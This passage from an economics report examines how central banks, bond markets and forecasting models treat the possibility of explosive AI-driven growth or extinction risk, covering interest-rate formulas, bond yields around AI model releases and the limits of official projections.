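Among the central banks covered here, only the Bank of England has put transformative AI in the title of an event. On 23 and 24 June 2026 it held a conference at its headquarters on what transformative AI would mean for economic structure and monetary policy. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, opened the conference. Catherine Mann, from the committee that sets British interest rates, chaired the first session, and Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, closed the conference.

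The Bank of England's *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists 23 speakers over about 12 hours of sessions, but only one, Anton Korinek, had long-run growth under transformative AI as his stated subject. His keynote, which also covered policy responses and steering technological progress, lasted 75 minutes. The Bank gave twice as much time to talks on forecasting and statistical tools for central banks, many of them based on machine learning, by speakers from institutions including the Bank of Japan, the Swiss National Bank and the Central Bank of Egypt.

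Two other talks came close to discussing acceleration. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College discussed AI as "an innovation in the method of innovation", the idea Warsh took up in November. Paul Soto, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asked whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A light bulb is a useful product that raises productivity until everyone has one, a dynamo is a general-purpose technology, and a microscope is a tool that makes research itself more productive. Only the microscope could start the feedback loop between technology and research, and even a very good research tool would not necessarily make the loop strong enough for explosive growth.

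The remaining sessions covered the effects of AI on firms, jobs and monetary policy. Economists from the Reserve Bank of Australia and the Bank of England presented research on managers and company surveys, and others from the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy discussed how a central bank should respond when AI raises productivity. Bharat Chandar of Stanford spoke about AI's recent effects on employment. Pill chaired a panel on the long-run natural rate, and Rachel was one of its two speakers. The two-day programme was clearly not devoted to explosive growth, though titles are an imperfect guide to what people say and any of these speakers may have mentioned it.

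The European Central Bank sent two economists to London. One compared the productivity gains from AI in the private and public sectors, and the other presented a statistical method based on neural networks.

### How the publications compare

In the table, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a loss of control over AI, not a recession or mass unemployment. The speeches by Warsh, Barr and Paulson are the only entries by people who help set US interest rates. None of the three describes output growth that keeps accelerating, although the jobless boom in Barr's speech might lead to it. Only the Dallas Fed's article includes an extinction scenario. No entry assigns a probability to explosive growth.

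| Publication or event | Explosive growth | Catastrophe | Model | Numbers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed article, June 2025 | Yes, as a benign singularity | Yes, extinction | None for the extremes | For the trend and the modest boost | None, but sees little evidence for the extremes |
| Barr's speech, February 2026 | Not explicitly; a "jobless boom" | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
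| Paulson's speech, March 2026 | No | No | No | Productivity growth and interest rates | None; declines to name the likeliest |
| BIS annual report, June 2026 | Yes, as accelerating growth | No | Yes, but without published equations | Curves to 2060 | None |
| Bank of England conference, June 2026 | Yes, in Korinek's keynote | Not a listed topic | Yes, in several talks | Vary by speaker | None in the programme |
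| Warsh's speech, November 2026 | No, but AI may speed up the making of ideas | No; warns of attacks on infrastructure | Yes, by Board staff | None for the scenarios | None |

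## What explosive growth or extinction risk would do to interest rates

In Paulson's most optimistic scenario, r* is 1.5 percent after inflation. If AI made everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, the textbook formula would put r* at about 11 percent. A serious risk of extinction would also raise it. If the formula is right, investors who expected either outcome would already be demanding high interest rates on long-term loans, and central banks could look for signs of those expectations in bond prices. Economists disagree about whether bond prices would show them.

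### The standard formula

Growth raises r* partly because people who expect to be richer see less need to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. Extinction risk also discourages saving, because people may not live to spend the money.

The formula is

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate on a safe loan, ρ is impatience (the extra return people want just for waiting), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. The parameter γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

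The formula describes a lender who just breaks even. A dollar lent today returns 1 + r dollars, which the lender survives to spend with probability 1 − h. Growth reduces the value of each of those dollars by a factor of (1 + g)^γ, and impatience reduces it by a further factor of 1 + ρ. The lender breaks even when (1 + r)(1 − h) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ, which at low rates is almost the same as the simple sum above.

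With an impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1, the sum gives these rates:

| Growth in consumption | Yearly risk of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | None | 3 percent |
| 10 percent | None | 11 percent |
| 30 percent | None | 31 percent |
| 2 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent |

A yearly extinction risk of 5 percent is extreme, since it would leave humanity a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 years. It would add five percentage points to the interest rate whatever the value of γ. The effect of growth is much less certain, because economists use values of γ from about 0.5 to 5. At 10 percent growth, that range gives interest rates from 6 to 51 percent.

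### Whether interest rates really follow growth

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum to infer what investors expected from AI. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a November 2023 paper by Chow and co-authors, tested the link between growth and interest rates. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by taking ordinary bond yields and subtracting a guess about inflation based on past inflation. This paper instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters expected an extra percentage point of yearly growth over the next decade, real rates tended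 to rise by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, with an average of about 0.5. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real yields also tended to come before faster growth.

Real rates consistently rise with expected growth, but changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. The size of the effect is hard to extrapolate, because no rich country's forecasters have expected 10 percent growth since inflation-linked bonds became common. If the real rate is 3 percent at 2 percent growth, the average estimate of a 0.5-point rise per point of growth would give a real rate of 7 percent at 10 percent growth, while Rachel's ratio of 1.5 would give 15 percent.

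The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who expects to die early can still save for their children, which would be pointless if everyone died.

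In the June 2026 update of their paper, Chow and co-authors still find that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026) by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi.

### Long-term rates since 2022

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues fitted a line through past yields and growth, which implied that the economy would grow 2.6 percent a year over the following decade. They warned that this took the data "far too seriously", but thought a figure that low was clearly incompatible with 30 percent growth.

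By 2 December 2026, the same yield had risen to 2.91 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). On the same line, that corresponds to growth of about 4 percent a year. A decade of growth at that rate would be extraordinary for the United States and close to what Moll and Imas expect, but far from explosive.

But yields can rise for many reasons. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. He thought heavy borrowing by AI companies was probably adding to it, citing a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. In August, the ordinary 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. Richmond (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Level Since 2007*, blamed federal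 deficits and spending on AI infrastructure.

Halperin draws a narrower conclusion than the original argument may suggest. The 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent in March, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this is strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect growth of 10 or 30 percent soon. He said growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from interest rates.

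### Who receives the income from AI

The formula treats the whole population as one household that shares in all growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two papers on what happens when people have to worry about their share, and the papers reach opposite conclusions.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will one day take over all work and that the income from it will go to people in proportion to the capital they own at that moment. Owning capital therefore pays its ordinary return and also secures a larger share of future AI income. People who lend their money instead give up that extra share, so they demand higher interest to compensate. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent if households do not compete for future AI income.

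When everyone saves more to get ahead of others, nobody gains an advantage. The extra saving makes capital more plentiful and lowers its productive return, while the interest rate stays high. A central bank that estimated r* from the returns on ordinary investments would therefore set its rate too low.

Current interest rates show no sign of this race. The two-year Treasury yield was below 5 percent in early December 2026, even before subtracting inflation. Maresca assumes that every household in the model shares the beliefs of people who forecast AI progress closely, but acknowledges that most real households probably do not. The result is better read as a warning about what could happen if those beliefs spread.

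Maresca's second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes an economy in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In this economy, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, although the standard formula would predict a much higher rate. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

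The explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, is that different people own shares and safe bonds. AI makes shareholders rich. The people whose saving determines the price of bonds own few shares and may lose their wages. They become poorer as the economy grows, so they are eager to save and accept a low return in exchange for safety.

The formula still works if g stands for the consumption growth of the people who buy bonds. With an impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1, bond buyers who expect their consumption to fall by 1 percent a year will lend at a real rate of zero, however fast the economy is growing.

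Something must also stop shareholders from borrowing at near zero to buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. They might fear a crash, or banks might refuse to lend them enough. The low rate is therefore most plausible when AI profits are both concentrated and risky. If governments shared the gains widely, or most workers held shares through their pensions, the standard result would be more likely to hold.

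The two papers differ mainly in how people can respond to automation. In the first paper, households are all alike and compete for capital before AI arrives, so none ends up poor. In the second, some people cannot or do not invest in the boom, and they rely on safe bonds for protection against it.

Faster growth could also leave interest rates low for reasons unrelated to inequality. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, growth that everyone shares doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable to them. New products could have a similar effect. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds decades to life may save for it even if they also expect to be rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and co-authors accept these exceptions but note that extinction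 risk would raise interest rates even in such economies.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

To infer investors' beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The standard formula implies that yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth sooner.

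They then used forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the encouraging releases.

Thirty dates make a small sample, and other things also moved bond markets in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated their calculation with thousands of sets of random dates. For the 17 encouraging releases, falls as striking as the real ones came up less than 1 percent of the time using a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4 percent of the time using 30. In another test, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, the figures are 3 and 12 percent. Yields still fall whichever three dates Andrews and Farboodi leave out, but leaving out some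 sets of three makes the falls statistically insignificant. This is decent evidence that yields fell around encouraging releases, and the evidence is stronger for the weeks closest to them.

The reason is much harder to identify. In a simple version of the standard model with a γ of 2, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over 30 releases. Alternatively, it would have had to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points, or 3 points in total. Investors would have had to conclude that impressive AI models slow consumption growth or make extreme outcomes less likely, and by implausibly large amounts.

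Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. The first is Maresca's, in which the gains go to people who do not set the price of bonds. The second is that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain, which raises demand for safe assets. The third is that investors expect faster growth to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases. The first two explanations both depend on gains for shareholders, yet neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a clear pattern. However, the largest gains may have gone to owners of private AI companies, whose shares do not trade daily.

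Daniel Björkegren, whose work Andrews and Farboodi discuss, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that ownership matters, because developers earn less from a model that others can run themselves. It is hard to reconcile with any theory in which AI progress lowers yields regardless of who owns the models.

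*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, an analysis by the large bond fund manager PIMCO, suggests that AI could lower neutral interest rates over the medium term, even if it raises growth in the long run. It attributes this possible decline to precautionary saving and confidence in public finances.

### Investment, precaution and the machine economy

Interest rates depend on how much firms want to borrow as well as on how willing people are to save. In the keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek described two opposing effects of AI on r*, drawing on unfinished notes with Mikael Juselius of the Bank of Finland. Companies want to invest heavily in data centres, chips and power stations, which pushes r* up. Workers who fear for their jobs save more, which pushes it down.

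Precautionary saving can sharply lower interest rates even when people expect high growth on average. Suppose a worker has a 90 percent chance of consuming 20 percent more next year and a 10 percent chance of being laid off and consuming half as much. On average, the worker's consumption will grow by 13 percent. If that growth were certain, a worker with a γ of 2 and an impatience of 1 percent would lend only at a real rate of about 29 percent or more. With the risk of a layoff, the same worker would accept about minus 1.5 percent, because an extra dollar would be so valuable after losing the job.

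Korinek notes that the size of this effect depends on household finances. A family that already spends its whole pay cheque may have nothing to put aside, however much it fears automation. Households could also draw down their savings once the feared layoffs arrive, so precautionary saving might hold r* down before the disruption but much less during it.

Rachel (2026), *What next for r*?*, gives estimates for more moderate cases, defining r* as the interest rate at which the wealth households want to hold equals the funds that firms, governments and foreigners want to use. Rachel estimates that r* is now about 0.6 percent across advanced economies, within a range of 0 to 1.2 percent, and expects it to decline gently without AI.

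In Rachel's main AI scenario, growth rises by 0.75 percentage points for a decade and by 0.25 points after that. Firms' markups over costs rise from 14 to 16 percent, and capital's share of income from 34 to 35 percent. In a more pessimistic scenario, growth rises by only 0.25 points, but markups rise by 6 points and capital's share by 4. r* rises by less than a percentage point in both scenarios. A higher r* therefore doesn't prove that there is a productivity boom, since r* can also rise when capital's share of income increases and growth hardly changes.

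If machines could produce everything, including more machines, r* would depend mainly on how productive they were. Korinek gives the formula

r* = A − δ

Here A is the value of a machine's yearly output as a share of the machine's value, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. (Both letters had other meanings in the earlier equations for research.) In the earlier example of self-copying machines, A is 50 percent and δ is 5 percent, so the owners earn 45 percent. They will not lend for less, so r* is 45 percent.

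The standard formula still holds here, but it works in reverse. The machines determine the interest rate, and savers' preferences then determine how fast the economy grows. With an impatience of 1 percent, a γ of 2 and no extinction risk, an interest rate of 45 percent implies growth of 22 percent.

Korinek expects machine-made goods to keep getting cheaper if AI remains under control, while services that need a human touch stay scarce. A real interest rate would then depend heavily on which goods or services it is measured in. Suppose a loan pays 45 percent a year measured in machine-made goods, and their price falls by 30 percent a year relative to haircuts. Measured in haircuts, the same loan pays only about 1.5 percent (1.45 × 0.7 ≈ 1.015). The r* that matters to a central bank would lie between these two rates, depending on how much weight its inflation index gave to each category.

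### What bond prices can tell a central bank

Real yields of about 3 percent are good evidence that most bond investors are not confident explosive growth will arrive within a few years and make people like them much richer. If they were, they would probably demand a higher rate to lend to the government for a decade.

Yields are a poor guide to what investors think of less likely outcomes. Suppose the real interest rate would normally be 3 percent, but that growth might jump to 30 percent a year in 20 years' time and raise the rate to 31 percent from then on. With the standard formula, the yield on a 30-year bond depends on how likely investors think the jump is:

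| Chance of explosive growth from year 20 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Certain | 12.3 percent |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth raises the yield on a 30-year bond by only a third of a percentage point. If the explosion happens, the lender will be so rich that the repayment is worth almost nothing to them, but in the other 90 percent of cases it is worth as much as before. The bond's price therefore falls by a little under a tenth, which is a small change when spread over 30 years. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the 30 years would have nearly the same effect. Ordinary market movements easily hide changes of this size. The two-year Treasury yield rose by 0.17 percentage points in one week around the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

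Expecting either faster growth or extinction would raise interest rates, so even a large rise in yields would not be enough to tell which one investors expected, as Andrews and Farboodi noted in an earlier draft of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). Share prices would be of limited help in distinguishing the two. Extinction would make shares worthless, but faster growth could make them rise or fall, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

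Comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds of the same maturity can rule out some explanations for the fall in yields around AI releases. A higher risk of extinction, or of a world where money no longer matters, lowers both prices in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio did change around these releases for bonds with maturities of about nine years and longer. Beliefs about those outcomes therefore cannot fully explain why yields fell, though they may be part of the reason.

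Bond yields also differ from r*. The ten-year real yield of 2.91 percent is more than two percentage points above Rachel's estimate of r* for advanced economies. Part of such a gap can come from the extra return investors want for tying up money for a decade, and part from central banks' efforts to restrain inflation. A central bank that treated the whole yield as a growth forecast would therefore mistake some of the effects of its own policy for expected growth.

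Investors also have little reason to correct prices that understate the chance of explosive growth or extinction. Someone who foresees explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but may wait years for others to agree and would collect much of the profit when money mattered less. Someone who foresees extinction can borrow and spend now, but few lenders would finance this on a large scale. Low yields are therefore weaker evidence against either outcome than against an ordinary boom, where a correct forecast pays off sooner and the profit is still useful.

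## Why official forecasts leave these scenarios out

A standard forecast has no place for an official to record a 10 percent chance of explosive growth. At most central banks, staff estimate potential output from past data, use models to project growth and inflation over the next few years, and adjust the results by judgement. Policymakers then agree on a forecast, as they usually do at the Bank of England, or each submit their own, as they do at the Fed. An explosive path can drop out at every stage, mostly for sensible reasons, but the reasons for leaving it out of a baseline forecast may not justify failing to study it.

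### Forecasts stop after two or three years

The projections in the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in July, end in 2028, and the Bank of England's forecasts cover three years. These horizons suit the forecasts' purpose because a change in interest rates has most of its effect within that time. The FOMC will also meet more than twenty times before the end of 2029, so it can respond to later events as they happen.

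Most economists in one survey also expected AI to have little effect within this period. In early 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked 45 economists about the next two years. Almost 60 percent expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

The "longer run" column in the Fed's economic projections has no end date, but it still wouldn't capture explosive growth, because members estimate long-run growth "in the absence of further shocks". A member who expected AI to automate research in 2032 could reasonably treat that as a further shock and still enter 2 percent growth.

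Households and firms, however, look further ahead than 2028. *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy*, a Chicago Fed article by Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues (2026), simulates an economy in which productivity grows one percentage point faster than usual for ten years. If people never expect the faster growth to last, inflation falls and the central bank should cut its interest rate by about 0.75 percentage points. If they foresee all ten years, they start spending their future income now, which raises r*, and the bank should raise its rate by about 0.5 points. Growth expected beyond the forecast period can therefore determine whether a central bank should raise or cut its rate today.

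In the same model, a central bank that overlooks the rise in r* and waits for inflation to appear overheats the economy more and has to raise rates further. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, suggested that real households might bring forward less spending than those in the model, partly because many cannot borrow against future income. The model still produced the same pattern when Barlevy and colleagues assumed that about a third of households spend whatever they earn.

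A three-year forecast horizon is safe only while few people expect explosive growth. Bond yields suggest that few investors confidently expect it, but a forecast that ends in 2028 would not help a central bank decide how to respond if more of them did.

### Estimates of potential output come from past data

*The OECD potential output estimation methodology*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes a typical way to estimate potential output. Economists split output into the contributions of labour, capital and efficiency. They then remove the effects of booms and recessions, mostly with a filter, which is a formula that fits a smooth line through past data.

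The trend line is least reliable at its most recent point, because the later data that would show whether a recent rise was a boom or a new trend don't exist yet. The OECD's economists reduce this problem by adjusting efficiency and workforce participation for the business cycle before they apply the filter.

A very simple filter shows how slowly such an estimate can adjust. Suppose that each quarter the estimate of trend growth closes 5 percent of the distance to actual growth. After n quarters, 0.95^n of the original error remains. If trend growth suddenly jumps from 2 to 10 percent a year and actual growth jumps with it, the estimate develops like this:

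| Time since the jump | Estimated trend growth | Share of the jump recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 percent | 19 percent |
| 2 years | 4.7 percent | 34 percent |
| 3.5 years (14 quarters) | 6.1 percent | 51 percent |
| 5 years | 7.1 percent | 64 percent |
| 10 years | 9.0 percent | 87 percent |

The errors also accumulate. If the central bank projected potential output forward at the estimated trend rate, it would see an output gap of about 7 percent after one year and about 20 percent after three and a half years, although the true gap was zero throughout. It would wrongly conclude that the economy was severely overheating and raise interest rates.

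If growth kept rising, the estimate would never catch up. With growth rising by 0.1 percentage points every quarter, the gap would widen to almost 2 percentage points and remain that size.

No central bank would follow a filter that far. If output surged while inflation fell, staff would override the estimate within a few quarters. The filter is more dangerous early in an acceleration, when the change is small enough to look like an ordinary boom. If trend growth rose from 2 to 3 percent, the same calculation would show a gap of about 1 percent after one year and 2.5 percent after three and a half.

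Judgement has not prevented long-lasting errors. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, who write the Money and Banking commentary, compared early estimates of the output gap with today's estimates for 111 quarters since 1993. The early estimates came from Fed staff and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress. They differed from today's by an average of 1.2 percentage points. In 21 quarters, the early estimate put output on the wrong side of potential.

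The errors also ran in the same direction for years. From 2002 to 2014, every early estimate put output too low relative to potential, by an average of 1.5 points. For the next five years, the early estimates were too high. The direction changed again in 2021, when early estimates showed idle capacity in an economy that now appears to have been running above potential. Today's estimates may also be revised, so these errors show how much economists changed their estimates, not how far the early ones were from the true values.

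Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point out that filters eventually catch up with a one-time gain in what the economy can produce but lag behind a change in trend growth for years. They cite research by Athanasios Orphanides, who blamed the high inflation of the 1970s mainly on policymakers who had missed a slowdown in trend growth and thought the economy had room to expand. If AI raised trend growth, the usual methods would underestimate it, and interest rates would be too high.

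A central bank has good reason not to revise its estimate of potential output after every strong quarter. But this caution means that the estimate would be among the last official figures to reflect explosive growth, so a stable estimate is poor evidence that such growth hasn't begun.

### Models return to steady growth

The standard models start from a balanced growth path and calculate how the economy moves away from it after a shock and then comes back. Economists who use these models to study AI usually add a shock to productivity.

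The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, uses the bank's own model of the American economy to simulate what happens when households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in a year. They immediately spend and invest more, before the economy can produce more, so inflation rises and the Fed raises interest rates. When the productivity gains arrive, potential output rises, inflation falls back towards 2 percent and the Fed can cut rates.

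Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also consider two less favorable scenarios. If the Fed keeps its rate constant throughout, inflation stays well above target even after the gains arrive, because higher productivity has raised r*. If the gains never arrive, growth in output and investment drops sharply, but inflation remains high because demand has grown but potential output has not.

The Chicago Fed's simulation illustrates the size of AI shock economists normally put into such a model. It adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth for ten years, after which growth returns to normal, leaving productivity about 10 percent above its old path. If productivity grew by 10 percent a year instead of 2 over that decade, it would end up 113 percent above the old path.

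A modeller could enter the larger shock, but the results would be hard to trust. Many of these models approximate curves with straight lines, which is accurate only near the balanced growth path. If the Chicago model were fully linear, a shock eight times as large would raise the interest rate eight times as much, by 4 points instead of 0.5.

Such an approximation can fail when it estimates how much less people value an extra dollar as they get richer. If γ is 1, people who become 10 percent richer value an extra dollar about 9 percent less, and a straight line gives 10 percent, which is close enough. But people who become 113 percent richer value it 53 percent less, while the straight line gives 113 percent, which would mean the extra dollar makes them worse off. Economists can avoid this particular error by working in logarithms or solving the equations exactly.

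They cannot fix the other problem so easily. The St. Louis Fed's model treats productivity growth as exogenous, so nothing else in the model affects it. Higher output therefore can't fund research that improves technology, and even an enormous shock would not start the feedback loop behind explosive growth. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan acknowledge this limitation, but they have in mind how interest rates might speed up or slow down AI adoption.

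Economists can build models without this limitation, as Rungcharoenkitkul did at the BIS. They could assume that growth accelerates for twenty years until an energy shortage brings it down to a new constant rate, and calculate the path year by year. Such a model would probably predict next year's inflation less accurately than the standard one. A central bank can sensibly keep the standard model for its baseline and use another for extreme cases.

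### The most likely path hides small chances of large changes

Suppose an official sees a 90 percent chance that growth will be 2 percent in some future year and a 10 percent chance that it will be 20 percent. The weighted average is 3.8 percent, but the most likely outcome and the median are both 2 percent. The Fed asks for the most likely outcome, so the official enters 2 percent, the same figure as a colleague who considers explosive growth impossible.

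The published summaries can also hide the fact that some members expect explosive growth. In June 2026, 18 members submitted projections, and their answers for longer-run growth ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 percent, with a median of 2.0. If the three most optimistic members had entered 20 percent instead, the full range would have changed, but the median would have stayed the same, and so would the central tendency, because it excludes the three highest answers.

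The Fed adds error bands to its projections, based on forecasters' errors over the previous 20 years. For growth in the third year, the band is plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. The median projection for 2028 is 2.2 percent, so the band runs from zero to 4.4 percent. The Fed estimates that growth has about a 70 percent chance of falling inside such a band.

The band cannot show how likely a technological explosion is, because it is based on forecast errors from 20 years that included a financial crisis and a pandemic but no such explosion. A bell curve of the same width would put the chance of growth above 10 percent at about one in 5,000, but that figure is unreliable for the same reason. The Federal Reserve warns that the bands may not match members' current views. Members can indicate whether they see more risk of unusually high or low growth, but not how extreme the growth might be.

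The most likely path is a better baseline than the average. In the example, average growth of 3.8 percent would be wrong in both cases, and an interest rate set for it would probably suit neither economy. But the same Fed report says that officials should look beyond the baseline when they set rates. They consider how likely other outcomes are and how much damage each could do, which is a reason to study an improbable growth explosion separately.

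### The data show little so far

Wynne and Derr gave the extreme scenarios little weight because they saw little empirical evidence for either, and officials apply a similar test to more modest claims. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, is optimistic about AI. In the speech the bank published, he bases his optimism on studies of particular occupations and conversations with business leaders, and mentions that 77 percent of the bank's staff use an approved AI tool. But he thinks it would be "risky" to count on future productivity growth to solve today's inflation problem, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

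This caution makes sense when inflation is high. Consumer prices rose 4.1 percent in the year to May 2026 on the Fed's preferred measure. Officials can already see AI companies competing for workers and equipment. According to Money and Banking, investment in computers, software and research was adding about one percentage point to American growth by early 2026, almost as much as at the 1999 peak. The evidence that AI has made the whole economy more productive is much weaker.

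Whether productivity growth has picked up also depends on the measure. Barlevy and colleagues find that output per hour has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since 2023, compared with 1.1 percent from 2011 to 2019. But the St. Louis Fed reports that total factor productivity has grown by 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent. In the last four quarters of that period, it grew by 0.32 percent. Output per hour rises when workers get more equipment or when firms use existing equipment more intensively. The St. Louis Fed's figures are meant to exclude both effects, so they suggest that much of the recent improvement came from something other than better technology.

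Productivity data could well be weak at first even if AI eventually has a large effect. *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?* (Görtz, Gunn and Lubik, 2025) uses past productivity data to study what happens when people learn of a promising technology. Measured productivity hardly changes at first and then rises gradually as the technology spreads, while the rest of the economy reacts sooner because people feel richer. Today's strong investment and doubtful productivity gains fit this pattern, but they would also fit a boom that ends in disappointment.

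Forecasters sometimes include an effect before it shows up in the data. According to the Canadian bank BMO, the CBO assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which would make output 1 percent higher by 2036. That effect is too small to detect in today's figures, so the CBO is making a judgement about the technology's future, as it would be if it assumed an extra 8 points.

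Forecasters can reasonably demand stronger evidence for 8 points than for 0.1, because 8 would be a far greater break with history. Estimates of AI's effects can also change quickly. BMO notes that Anthropic's researchers first estimated that AI could add 1.8 points to annual labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 a few months later. A baseline that followed each new estimate would change abruptly from one quarter to the next.

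Last year's productivity figures are poor evidence about whether explosive growth is coming, because its first signs would probably appear in AI laboratories. A central bank that waits for the change to show up in GDP will find out late.

### Forecasts can change what people expect

In the St. Louis Fed's exercise, the mere belief that a productivity boom is coming raises inflation. A central bank that forecast 10 percent growth might create that belief. Households would spend income they did not yet have, and if the growth never came, the bank would have helped cause the high inflation and weak growth of the exercise's bad outcome.

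Investors also treat forecasts as hints about interest rates. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, describes how this happens at the Bank of England. The Bank usually bases its forecast on the interest rates that markets expect. If the forecast then shows inflation below target in two or three years, investors conclude that the Bank plans to set lower rates than they had assumed. A baseline with explosive growth would probably imply much higher rates, so publishing it could immediately raise the cost of mortgages and government debt.

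However, the public hears dramatic predictions about AI whether or not central banks discuss them. The St. Louis Fed article mentions Demis Hassabis's prediction that AI will have about ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Taylor warns that if central banks do not offer a central view, markets and commentators will supply their own.

Some evidence also suggests that people can read a severe scenario without mistaking it for a forecast. In April 2026 the Bank of England published scenarios for the energy shock that followed the conflict with Iran. Investors who answered its survey gave different expectations for interest rates in each scenario, and market prices still implied that inflation would return to target. But professional investors are familiar with energy shocks, and the public reaction to the Dallas Fed's chart suggests that AI scenarios are easier to misread.

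The risk to expectations is a reason to be careful about publishing a scenario, but a central bank that fears such misreadings can still work one out privately.

### How official scenarios handle improbable and distant events

In April, the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of its usual central forecast. It had replaced that forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, with a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. The most severe April scenario assumed energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options prices.

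Taylor welcomes scenarios but calls them "a complement not a substitute" for the central forecast. In his view, a scenario always departs from some central case, even an unpublished one, and an error in the central case carries over into every scenario built on it. To make sense of new information, households and firms also need to know what the Bank considers most likely.

Taylor notes in a footnote that economists can depart from the central case by changing either the data they put into the model, such as the price of oil, or the model itself, for example by making wages respond more strongly to inflation. A scenario of explosive growth requires changing the model so that higher output leads to better technology. This takes more work than changing the oil price, and there is no options market from which to estimate the scenario's probability.

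Taylor's account of past forecast errors supports leaving explosive growth out of the baseline. Recent Bank of England forecasts assumed a rebound in spending that did not happen. They assumed it partly because the market interest rates in the forecast were so high that they would have pushed inflation below target unless something else raised demand. Taylor concludes that a central bank should generally not have to predict shocks to make its forecast work. A baseline that needed an AI breakthrough in a particular year would have the same weakness.

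But his account also shows why a scenario can be useful when nobody can predict the event. In late 2022, British inflation was far above the Bank's forecast of August 2021, largely because energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Taylor, the Bank could have predicted much of the inflation if it had known those prices in advance. It couldn't have known them, but it could have calculated how such prices would affect inflation.

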